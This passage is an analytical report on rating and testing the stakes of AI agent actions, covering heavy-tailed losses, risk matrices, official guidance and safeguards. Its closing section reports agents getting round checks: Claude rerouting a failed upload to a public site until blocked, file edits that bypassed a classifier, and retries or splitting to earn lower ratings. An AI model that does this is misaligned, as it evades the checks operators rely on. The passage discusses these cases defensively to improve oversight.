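A language model with enough context might have done better in some cases. Rogers made a kind of change that specialists already considered dangerous, so a model might have recognised the danger from the text alone. To catch CrowdStrike's fault, it would have had to compare a rule with the sensor's code and notice the missing input. At AWS, it would have had no new proposal to read.

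Reach and dependents do best in the table, but they would have flagged other changes to the same systems just as strongly, and nearly all of those changes presumably went well. A measure of stakes should rate these changes equally, but that doesn't help an operator choose which of a thousand DNS updates to inspect.

For systems like these, a permanent limit on what any change can do may be more useful than another review. A limit on the number of routes would have protected Rogers's core whatever rating the change had received. But the limit has to fail safely. Cloudflare's outage happened because its software crashed when a file reached its size limit.

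## How can a stakes estimate be tested when the worst losses are rare and late?

The obvious way to test stakes estimates is to compare them with the losses that follow. This works for mistakes that are common and quick to show up, such as wrong text on a product page, but it works badly for the losses that matter most, because they may not happen during the test or may come to light only after it ends. Rogers did, in a sense, test its risk ratings this way before its 2022 outage, and its algorithm lowered them because five phases had succeeded.

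### How a few losses can make up most of the total

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. The probability that a loss $X$ is larger than $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{\theta}{x}\right)^{a}, \quad x \ge \theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the smallest possible loss and $a$ is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. If $a$ is 2, losses above 10 million dollars are 100 times as rare as losses above 1 million, but if $a$ is 1.2 they are only about 16 times as rare.

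When $a$ is above 1, the largest fraction $q$ of losses are, on average, $q^{-1/a}$ times the size of the overall average. Multiplying by $q$ gives their share of the total:

$$\text{share held by the largest fraction } q = q^{\,1-1/a}$$

The table gives this share for the largest 1%. It also shows how much of the total loss a score would prevent if it caught 60% of incidents, depending on which 60%.

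| Tail index | Share held by the largest 1% | Prevented by catching the smallest 60% | Prevented by catching the largest 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 46% | 14% | 92% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 26% | 84% |
| 2 | 10% | 37% | 77% |

With an index of 1.2, a score that catches 60% of incidents could prevent anywhere from a seventh of the harm to nearly all of it, depending on which incidents it catches. If it caught small and large incidents equally well, it would prevent 60% of the harm in the long run, but its result for any one year would depend heavily on whether it caught that year's largest incident.

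Short records also tend to make the average loss look smaller than it is. A record of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of containing none of the largest 1% of losses. With a tail index of 1.2, a company missing those losses from its record would typically underestimate its average loss by nearly half, and its data would not reveal the mistake.

When $a$ is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and so is the expected loss. The average of the recorded losses never settles as more data come in. When $a$ is 0.7, a record ten times as long typically has an average about 2.7 times as high.

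The amount of money in the world is limited, so no real loss can be infinite. Chen and Wang (2024) accept this limit in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit real losses better than models with a finite mean. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) mentions that cutting the distribution off at some maximum avoids an infinite mean. But the average then depends on the maximum. Suppose the smallest loss is 10,000 dollars and the index is 0.7. Capping every loss at 100 million dollars gives an average of about 505,000 dollars, while capping it at 1 billion gives about 1.03 million.

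Hard limits on what an agent can pay out or delete also let an operator estimate its average loss much better, even if it has never had a catastrophe, because it knows its largest possible loss.

### Measured tails

Researchers often estimate the tail index with the Hill method, which uses only the $k$ largest losses in a sample:

$$\hat{a} = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln X_j - \ln X_k\right)^{-1}$$

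Here $X_1$ is the largest loss and $X_k$ the smallest of the $k$. If the four largest losses are 8, 4, 2 and 1 million dollars, the estimate is 0.96. If the largest had been 80 million, the estimate would be 0.62.

As a rough guide, Chen and Wang suggest using the top 1% to 5% of the sample, which would be 3 to 15 of the 305 severe incidents in Meta's 2023 test. Even with 15 losses, a true tail index of 1.2 could easily be estimated as anything from 0.6 to 1.8. Values in that range can imply either an infinite average loss or a fairly moderate one.

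Chen and Wang also collect estimates from other fields.

| Losses | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Operational losses at banks, in eight lines of business | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Detected fraud at companies | 0.65 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta | about 0.85 |

The bank figures are probably the closest comparison for agent errors, because operational losses come from failed processes, human mistakes, system faults and fraud. Six of the eight business lines had an index below 1, but only two were clearly below 1 after allowing for sampling error. The DIPO database, another collection of operational losses, has a lighter tail. *Modelling Extremal Dependence for Operational Risk by a Bipartite Graph* (2019) estimates its index at about 1.63, which implies a finite average. That figure combines estimates for seven groups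 of losses, so one of the groups could have a heavier tail.

Researchers also disagree about which curve to fit. *Keep It Real* (2017) reports that a power law (the family that includes the Pareto distribution) and a lognormal distribution matched real operational losses about equally well. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve and the average is always finite. The same data can therefore be consistent with a finite or an infinite average.

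Cyber losses show the same problem. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) studied losses from 2008 to 2020 and found that they generally had infinite means, whatever the business sector. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used more than 5,000 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify over 150 cyber events that each hit several organisations. They fitted the number of victims, not dollar losses, and got a tail index of 0.74. A lognormal curve fitted slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

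They then extrapolated to an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data. Repeating the calculation on 10,000 resampled versions of the data gave an average wait of 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years, which is too uncertain to be much use to an insurer.

Counts of victims or records can also have heavier tails than the money lost. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, studied 1,713 US data breaches between 2005 and 2017 that each exposed more than 10,000 records. One in ten exposed more than a million, which would imply an index of 0.5 if the sizes followed a Pareto distribution. But cost rises more slowly than size. If cost is proportional to size raised to a power $b$, the index for cost is

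$$a_{\text{cost}} = \frac{a_{\text{size}}}{b}$$

Wheatley and colleagues cite one estimate of 0.76 for $b$, from moderate breaches, and another of 0.3, from data that include larger ones. The index for cost would be about 0.66 with the first figure and 1.67 with the second, so the choice determines whether the average cost is finite. They also report that Wheatley and other coauthors found in 2016 that breach sizes were becoming more heavy-tailed, while Edwards and colleagues found that they weren't.

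An operator also cannot safely extrapolate from small incidents to large ones. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) found that a power law adequately described identity thefts of more than about 70,000 records, but that including smaller thefts required a different curve.

### No loss history for agents yet

Nobody has comparable data for AI agents. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, say that closed claim histories for agents don't yet exist, so they use invented loss scenarios. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, explain that companies keep detailed logs of their own agents' failures but don't pool them, while public databases lack the detail needed for pricing. Agents also often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong output instead of crashing.

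Trout and colleagues report that an index of public incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but usage grew much faster, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. They warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The worst cases also seem to be getting worse, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. If the incident rate falls by 80% but the average loss per incident rises more than fivefold, expected loss per unit of usage goes up.

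They say only that agent losses "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody controls the largest risks. Trout's firm sells AI insurance and so stands to gain from that warning, but the figures for banks and cyber losses make it quite plausible. An operator with no data of its own would be wiser to assume a tail index near 1 than a bell curve.

### What a clean record proves

If an agent has made 1,000 changes without an incident, its true failure rate may still be well above zero. With a failure probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record is

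$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications. They gave it as an upper 95% limit for use with more than 30 trials.

After 1,000 clean changes, the limit is 0.3%. At 2,000 changes a day, the cap that Adams and colleagues report for Meta's busiest AI runbooks, that would be six failures a day. (On top of the 60 days without an incident, Meta requires a minimum number of landed changes, but it doesn't publish the number.)

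Some sources will also have clean records by luck. At Meta's 2023 rate of severe incidents, about 0.17% of diffs, about 18 of every 100 ordinary sources would make 1,000 changes without a severe incident and qualify for lighter review.

How long a clean record needs to be depends on the stakes. After 1,000 clean text corrections at 50 dollars a mistake, the expected loss per correction is at most about 15 cents, and nobody needs to check them one by one. After 1,000 clean database migrations at 2 million dollars a mistake, it could still be 6,000 dollars per migration. To show that the expected loss was below some acceptable amount $c$ when a mistake costs $L$, an operator would need about

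$$n = \frac{3L}{c}$$

clean trials. Bringing the limit for migrations down to 5 dollars would take 1.2 million of them. No shop will ever have that many, so it can't establish the safety of its migrations from its record alone.

The rule also assumes every trial has the same chance of failure. A new model, a new tool or a harder task breaks that assumption, and the operator must decide how much of the old record still applies. Trout and colleagues say the length of task agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, so a record covering several years would describe very different agents.

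### When harm surfaces late

Suppose half of all harms take more than 60 days to surface. An operator that judges each change 60 days after it goes live will record half of the harmful changes as harmless, so its measured harm rate will be half the true rate. A score trained on these records will also rate changes that cause slow harms as safe.

A review of all changes from the last 60 days does even worse, because harms from most of them have had less than 60 days to surface. If a hidden harm is equally likely to surface on any given day, the review would find only about 28% of the harms.

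An operator that knows what share of harms surface within its observation window can correct for harms that surface later. If it has counted four incidents and half surface in time, it should expect eight in total. But it can only learn that share by following some actions for much longer, and the corrected count will still omit harms that nobody ever notices.

Delays can be very long for data breaches. Wheatley and colleagues looked at 214 breaches that entered a public database in the second half of 2012. Half entered within 49 days of the breach and three quarters within 155, but a tenth took more than 570 days. These figures probably understate the delay, because they leave out undiscovered breaches. The delay had no apparent link to the breach's size, which suggests that a short window is no more likely to miss large breaches than small ones.

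Software faults can stay hidden even longer. The fault at Knight Capital dated from a change in 2005 and did its damage on 1 August 2012, so a reviewer who tracked the change for even five years would have labelled it safe. Trout and colleagues note that Anthropic's Mythos-class models have found security flaws that survived decades of expert review.

Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021), in *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, measured how the late discovery of software defects affects models trained to predict them. They used more than 4,000 defects from 19 open-source projects and trained 15 kinds of model twice, once with the labels available at the time and once with labels updated after later discoveries. All 15 found fewer of the real defects when trained on the earlier labels, although their warnings were about as likely to be right.

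Leaving out the "clean" labels from the newest release raised the share of defects found by about 30%. The "defective" labels can stay, because later discoveries never change them to "clean". Leaving out many releases eventually made the models worse, because the remaining data were sparse and old. Removing clean examples also makes defects look more common in the training data than they are, so a model's probabilities would probably be too high, even if it became better at ranking code.

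### Random checks of low-scored actions

If people review only actions with high scores, they will rarely discover high-stakes actions that received low scores. An operator can estimate how common these are by having someone carefully check a random sample of low-scored actions.

Rare failures make a stakes estimate hard to test. In Meta's worked example, a score passes 9,000 changes, four of which will cause an incident. A random check of 300 would have about an 87% chance of missing all four. By the 3/n rule, finding no harmful changes would show only that the rate was probably below 1%, so up to 90 of the 9,000 could still be harmful.

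Random checks are much better at finding actions whose stakes were scored too low. The reviewer asks how bad a mistake would have been, even if the action went well, and high-stakes actions are far more common than failures. If 2% of low-scored actions really have high stakes, checking 300 of them will find about six.

Henderson and colleagues did something similar with insurance claims that a language model had labelled as either one-offs or part of a wider event. They apparently found no errors in 300 randomly chosen claims labelled as one-offs, but the true error rate could still be 1%, or 1,000 in every 100,000 such claims.

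An operator can check actions with larger possible losses more often, as an auditor does with larger debts, provided it knows each action's chance $\pi_i$ of selection. The estimated total loss among all low-scored actions is then

$$\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{L_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $L_i$ is the loss found for action $i$. A harmful action with a 1-in-50 chance of selection counts 50 times. Heavy tails make the total unstable, because one million-dollar loss found with a 1-in-1,000 chance adds a billion dollars to the estimate. The check also depends on the reviewer. Someone who overlooks half of the faults will halve the estimated number of misses, and nobody can find a harm that has left no trace yet.

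### Replaying incidents and near misses

In a replay, the operator applies the score to a past action, using only information available beforehand, and records the rating. If the input includes a file's current history, and that history mentions the resulting incident, the result is worthless. Replays are a good way to find out whether a new score would have flagged a known kind of disaster, but they must also include harmless actions, because otherwise a score that flags everything would pass.

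Replay can't show how well a score will do on a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. The score's designers usually know the famous incidents, as Rogers's designers did, and may have fitted the score to them.

Near misses can add cases for testing an estimate. Wheatley and colleagues describe how nuclear engineers estimate the probability that a near accident would have become a real one. The Fukushima Daini plant went through the same 2011 earthquake and tsunami as its neighbour Daiichi, but happened to keep one external power line. Wheatley and colleagues ask whether Daini was better or just lucky. If we recorded only actual losses, we would count Daini as a success.

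An operator could count a near miss as a fraction of a loss. If an agent's command would have deleted the customer database but the connection failed, and such connections work nine times in ten, the near miss counts as 90% of a deletion. These fractions are often guesses, perhaps right only to within a factor of ten, but an incident log limited to losses above some minimum would leave the event out.

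### Causing failures on purpose

Operators can also deliberately plant harmful actions or break something. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers ask for chaos testing, which means disrupting parts of a system to see how the rest responds. Wheatley and colleagues suggest unannounced test attacks.

Testers can plant harmful actions and see how many the score flags, instead of waiting for real losses. If it flags 45 out of 50, it misses about 10% of actions like these, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 22%. The result applies only to the kinds of harm the testers thought of.

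Deliberately breaking something can test the size of the estimated loss, which the other checks rarely do. Suppose the shop's estimate is based on restoring the customer database in one hour. The engineer can delete the database in a copy of the system and time the recovery. If recovery takes nine hours, the part of the estimate that depends on lost time is too low by a factor of nine.

A copy usually lacks real customers and full traffic, so it may not reproduce a backlog like the one that prolonged the AWS outage, or show how many customers would leave. The test also can't show how often those failures happen naturally, because the testers choose which ones to cause.

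### Testing ranking and magnitude separately

A score can rank actions perfectly even if every loss estimate is off by a factor of 100. The engineer could use such a score to choose her ten checks, but not to decide whether a check was worth its cost or how much insurance to buy. An operator should therefore report how well a score ranks actions separately from how accurate its loss figures are.

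Xu and colleagues do this for agents. They scored 5,000 recorded coding runs using signs such as irreversibility and blast radius. A randomly chosen bad case scored higher than a randomly chosen good one 63.7% of the time (an AUC of 0.637), modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They tested the dollar amounts on simulated customers and cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but their own rules set the "true" losses in that simulation. The rules look sensible, since an expert audit accepted 295 of the 300 labels it checked, but nobody has compared them with real claims.

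AUC can also barely change when a score misses the worst incident, because it gives every bad case equal weight. If the worst of 300 incidents drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom, AUC falls by at most 1/300. With a heavy tail, that one incident could account for much of the total loss. An operator should also report what share of the known losses came from the actions the score ranked highest, and how that share changes when the largest incident is excluded.

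An operator can test estimated loss amounts by grouping actions with similar estimates and comparing each group's total estimated loss with its total actual loss. Heavy tails make these totals unreliable. It is better to test the forecast chance that a loss exceeds a stated amount, such as 1 million dollars, because that chance is well defined even when the average loss is infinite.

In 2018, Wheatley and colleagues made such a forecast for the second half of the year. They predicted that hackers would expose a median of 0.5 billion US records, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The result was near the median, which is some evidence that the median was right but hardly tests the 5% estimate, because a total below 7 billion would be 95% likely if they were right and 99% likely if the true chance were only 1%. By the 3/n rule, it would take 60 half-years (30 years) without a total above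 7 billion to show that the chance was no higher than 5%.

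## How should the signs be combined, and what if they cannot be trusted?

Every sign misses something, so an operator will usually look at several. The online shop's engineer may know that a call is easy to reverse, affects every customer and moves no money, but she still needs a single order for reviewing the 300 calls. She can rate each call by its worst sign, add up weighted scores, or multiply the possible loss by its probability. These rules can rank the same two calls differently.

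### Three rules, two actions

The first action changes a setting in an app with a million users, and anyone on the team can change it back. The second sends one customer an email that can't be unsent. On a scale from 1 (least worrying) to 5, the setting change scores 1 for irreversibility and 5 for reach, while the email scores 5 for irreversibility and 1 for reach. The setting change has a 1% chance of being wrong, which would cost 20,000 dollars before someone reversed it. The email has a 5% chance of being wrong, which would cost 100 dollars. These figures are invented.

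| Rule | Changing the setting | Sending the email | Checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the worst sign | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| Add the scores, counting irreversibility twice | 7 | 11 | The email |
| Multiply probability by loss | 200 dollars | 5 dollars | The setting |

If an action is rated by its worst sign, a good score on one sign can't offset a bad score on another. Waghmare and Sufi use this rule within their reversibility classes, so a call with several effects gets the class of the worst one. The drawback is that too many actions can get the top rating. If each of five independent signs gives its top score to one action in ten, about 41% of actions will get the top rating. That would be 123 of the shop's 300 calls, when the engineer has time for only ten.

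With a weighted sum, the weights can decide the result. Counting reach twice instead of irreversibility would give the setting 11 and the email 7. Adding also assumes that a step from 1 to 2 matters as much as a step from 4 to 5. This is reasonable if every step multiplies the stakes by the same amount. For example, if each step in reach means ten times as many people, and each step in harm means ten times the loss per person, adding the steps amounts to multiplying people by loss. But a step from "restorable" to "irreversible" doesn't multiply any quantity.

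Multiplying gives an answer in dollars, which the engineer can compare with the cost of a check. The loss figure already includes irreversibility and reach, so they are not multiplied in separately. A wrong setting costs only 20,000 dollars because someone can reverse it, so adding points for reversibility would count the same fact twice. The weakness is that somebody has to estimate the loss. If the email has another customer's medical record attached, and disclosing it would cost 50,000 dollars, the email's expected loss rises to 2,500 dollars and it ranks first.

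A sensible compromise is to apply a fixed rule to the few signs that no other sign should offset, and rank everything else by expected loss. Waghmare and Sufi apply a fixed rule to disclosure. An operator can lower a call's class by recording a reason, unless the call discloses something to outsiders.

Some published scales don't specify how to combine the signs. On Anthropic's harm scale, 0 is a reversible action in the user's own workspace and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company. Dayos, the automation company in IMDA's framework, puts low-severity, fully reversible tickets in its bottom tier and high-severity, hard-to-reverse tickets in its top tier. On both scales the two signs get worse together, so neither scale has an obvious place for the setting or the email.

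### Why a risk matrix can rank backwards

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories on one side and severity categories on the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox argued that such grids can be worse than guessing. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains his argument and tests it on real data.

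Cox used a grid with two categories on each side. High likelihood with high severity counts as high risk, low with low counts as low risk, and the two mixed cells count as medium. He then considered hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises:

$$\text{frequency} = z - \text{severity}$$

For example, let both scales run from 0 to 1, with "high" starting at 0.5, and let $z$ be 0.75.

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Rating in the grid | Frequency × severity |
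|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | Low | 0.140 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

B has the lowest rating and more than twice the risk of the others. The ratings are reversed along the whole line, since every hazard in the low cell has a product of at least 0.125 and every hazard in a medium cell has a smaller one. Using the grid to decide whether a low or a medium hazard on this line is riskier would therefore always give the wrong answer, whereas tossing a coin would give the right one half the time.

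The order depends on frequency and severity moving in opposite directions. In a passage that Wolters Kluwer quotes, Cox accepted that matrices can be very useful when the two rise together. But he thought the opposite pattern might be common. Vatanpour and colleagues also expect this pattern, because people work hardest to prevent the worst events, which makes those events rare. The shop's calls follow it: errors are common in text corrections but do little harm, while errors in migrations are rare but do a great deal. Both would be medium in Cox's grid, although the migration's expected loss is 400 times as large.

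*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox about fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the small leak would arguably come out as medium risk and the large one as high. But the small leak adds up to about 52 pounds a week, five times as much as the large one. (This assumes that harm depends only on the total. Ten pounds at once might do more damage than the same amount in drips.)

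Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81, the condition Cox described, but the matrix still put the actual infections in a sensible order. For example, it rated Epstein-Barr virus, with a calculated risk of 90, as medium and TT virus, at 3, as low. The researchers produced a reversal only by adding invented hazards that fitted the trend in the data. However, the matrix's low category covered calculated risks from 0.003 to 3, a factor of 1,000.

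This is only mildly reassuring. The researchers chose the severity values themselves, from 10 to 100,000, so the "true" risks partly reflected their own judgment.

They conclude that people should still use matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them. They quote an international standard that lists the method's strengths as relative ease of use and quick ranking of risks. A grid is also easier to inspect than a score from a model trained on a million diffs. If the engineer disagrees with a rating, she can see which category caused it and argue about that.

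According to the same standard, ratings cannot be added up, because no particular number of low risks makes a medium one. This is a serious gap for agents. The grid would not show that the combined expected loss of the shop's 290 text corrections is nearly three quarters of the migration's, whatever rating each correction got.

Better categories fix many of the problems Cox found. Each step on either scale can represent a factor of ten, with the two scores added to get the rating. A text correction would get 3 for a 10% chance of error and 1 for a loss between 10 and 100 dollars, totaling 4. The migration would get 1 for a 0.1% chance and 6 for a loss between 1 and 10 million dollars, totaling 7. An action rated one point above another could still be the smaller risk, by up to a factor of ten, but an action rated two or more points higher would always be the larger risk. This grid is nearly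 as quick to use, as long as someone can guess each loss to within a factor of ten.

### Keeping two numbers apart

Another option is to keep likelihood and severity separate. Software security has a score for each. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, while the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. A company might have one flaw with a severity of 9.8 and a 0.1% chance of exploitation, and another with a severity of 7.5 and a 60% chance. It would probably start by fixing the second flaw, but someone who saw only the severity scores would start with the first.

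Multiplying the two numbers wouldn't give an expected loss, because a CVSS score isn't an amount of harm. A company can instead set a threshold for each number. The two numbers also overlap, because the basic CVSS score partly reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit.

Separate ratings for likelihood and severity are harder to act on than a single combined rating, but one can change without changing the other. If Rogers had rated its network upgrade this way, it could have lowered the likelihood rating after five successful phases while keeping the severity rating and the checks that depended on it.

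### What official guidance recommends for agents

IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact and lists factors for each, but it gives no weights or formula. It is more specific about which steps a person should approve, and suggests four kinds: high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data; irreversible ones, such as sending communications or making payments; unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median; and any others that users choose.

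An action needs approval if it fits any one of these descriptions, so the rule in effect judges each action by its worst sign. Applied literally, it would require approval for the email to one customer, but would require it for the setting that affects a million users only if someone had already judged that change high-stakes. The rule is therefore strictest where the sign is easiest to read, and it would stop many harmless emails. IMDA recognises that reviewers could be overloaded, and suggests tracking how often they reject an action and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate may mean they are approving everything.

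IMDA also sorts changes to agents by how much review they need. A small rewording of a prompt may get a light review, while a new model may need a full one. The rule for new models would have covered the agent at Anthropic that, after only a model upgrade, found a way to get code changed. The rule for small changes is riskier, because calling a change minor is itself an estimate of its stakes, and IMDA warns in the same passage that small modifications can have much larger effects.

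*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and agencies in other countries. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it recommends human approval "where the cost of error is high", for example before an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records. The test depends only on stakes, so an agent's good record wouldn't exempt it. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that people should keep oversight of actions that are high-impact or irreversible, so either sign is enough to require oversight.

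In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published its draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the draft recommended human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain amount. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the final guidance, published in October, links the amount of oversight to how important and risky each use is and to how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

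The FSB's list mixes stakes with likelihood, as a single "risk" rating does. It also leaves each bank to define when the agent must stop for approval, which is reasonable because a bank knows its own losses best. But the people who set those conditions may be the same people who want the agent to run quickly.

### Changing the stakes instead of predicting them

An operator can limit how much harm an action could do instead of trying to predict it. IMDA prefers system-enforced limits over prompt instructions, which an agent may ignore.

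Staged rollout gives the operator a reliable figure for blast radius, at least at first. When Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, introduced coding agents in October 2025, it gave them only to its own staff, kept them away from critical infrastructure and blocked outside tools connected through MCP. It is now extending access to other agencies, with contractors to follow. Clinton describes the same approach at Anthropic, where a small group gets an agent first and the security team watches the logs before expanding access.

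How much this helps depends on whether a fault shows itself in time. If the first stage covers a share $s$ of users, and a fault has a probability $d$ of appearing there, then the average loss, as a share of the full loss, is

$$d \times s + (1-d)$$

If the loss is proportional to the number of users and the operator stops as soon as the fault appears, a release that starts with 1% of users would reduce the average loss from a fault with a 90% chance of appearing in that first stage to about 11% of the full loss. For a dormant fault with a 7% chance of appearing in that stage, the average loss would be about 93% of the full loss.

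Saving the prior state makes it possible to check, before an action runs, a claim that the action can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi let an operator rate a call as restorable only with a declaration of what will be saved, how it will be restored and how long the copy will be kept. The system must confirm the copy before the call runs, and if saving fails, the call keeps its original class. A copy of one file can't justify a lower rating for a payment or an automated process that the same call triggers. Saved copies can't undo disclosure, and in a replay of 1,209 harmless runs they would have removed one approval request.

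Narrower permissions bring the list of what an agent could alter closer to what it will actually alter. They can also keep secrets away from the agent. Terminal 3, a data privacy company that IMDA describes, runs a payroll agent that receives only reference codes for employees, never their salaries or bank details, so nobody can trick it into leaking them. Clinton's team similarly keeps real credentials out of the environment where an agent runs, and a separate program adds them to requests on the way out. This prevents the credentials from being stolen, but the agent can still misuse them by sending a harmful request through that program. Narrow permissions also can't help when the task needs a dangerous one, as when an agent must be able to change the customer database in order to migrate it.

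A spending cap puts a dependable upper limit on how much money an agent's action can involve. Before each payroll run at Terminal 3, the human resources director caps the bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. With salaries of 500,000 dollars and a margin of 5%, the agent could transfer at most 525,000 dollars. But the cap wouldn't by itself stop the agent from paying the correct total to the wrong people, and it doesn't limit harm that involves no payment.

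Delaying when an action takes effect makes it reversible for a known period. Clinton recommends that personal agents that read web pages be allowed to draft emails, but that a person must review each one before it leaves the company. This works because the delay ends only when somebody has looked. A timed delay is weaker. If staff notice 30% of bad emails during a day's hold, the hold prevents about 30% of the loss. Over a weekend when nobody is looking, it may prevent none. A delay also doesn't help expose faults that become visible only once the action takes effect, and it does harm when the action is urgent, as with the patch for the checkout page.

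The operator should count safeguards when rating an action, but only while they work. If the engineer rates the migration lower because a backup exists, she should raise the rating again on the night the backup fails. Otherwise she repeats the mistake at Rogers, where a low rating removed some of the checks that had helped to justify it.

### When people and agents aim for a low rating

When a rating decides whose work gets checked, people have a reason to manipulate it. Someone can split a large payment into several small ones, or describe a change to a live system as maintenance. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, warns that people with an agenda can produce misleading ratings from a risk matrix. Manipulating a rating is easy when the person proposing the work also picks the categories.

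Splitting is well documented in banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and breaking up a deposit to avoid the report is itself a crime, known as structuring.

For coding agents, the closest evidence is about people who switch checks off. Anthropic reports that 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval. These figures show how many people will avoid a check that interrupts them often enough, but they don't show that users split or relabelled their work, since these users had no need to disguise anything. Clinton sees the same motive in employees who set up agents without permission, and blames the slowness of the approved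 route.

An agent can avoid a check without intending to deceive. In August 2026, ASD warned that agents may find loopholes that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user wanted. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. Claude was trying to get around a technical failure, not a rating, but an agent that keeps looking for other routes may find one that does the same harm and scores lower. The file edits that bypassed the classifier in the stress test of auto mode show that such routes exist.

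Repeated attempts make a harmful action more likely to get through. If a classifier misses 10% of harmful actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three versions has a 27% chance of getting one through. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier will often judge similar versions the same way. In auto mode, a person takes over after three blocks in a row, which limits retries. It would be wise to show that person all three attempts together.

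Some signs are easier to manipulate than others. Splitting an action into smaller ones reduces the money and reach of each piece, but each of a hundred separate emails is as irreversible as one email sent to a hundred people. Relabelling works on anything the person or agent under review reports, so an operator should take as many signs as possible from records that the person or agent can't edit, such as account permissions and database logs.

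An operator can also look for work that clusters just below a threshold. Suppose the shop made about 30 payments a month between 2,400 and 2,500 dollars and about 30 between 2,500 and 2,600 before it set its payment threshold at 2,500 dollars. If the figures afterwards are 55 and 5, somebody is probably adjusting payments to stay below the threshold. Random checks of low-scored actions would show whether they are splitting invoices or just negotiating better prices.

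Attempts to lower a rating are sometimes legitimate. If an agent divides the database migration into ten batches, and the engineer checks the first before the second starts, a mistake will probably damage only a tenth of the records. If the agent runs all ten batches in a row with no one checking, each batch looks smaller but the total stakes are the same. The pieces should therefore count as one action unless someone checks the result of each before the next begins.
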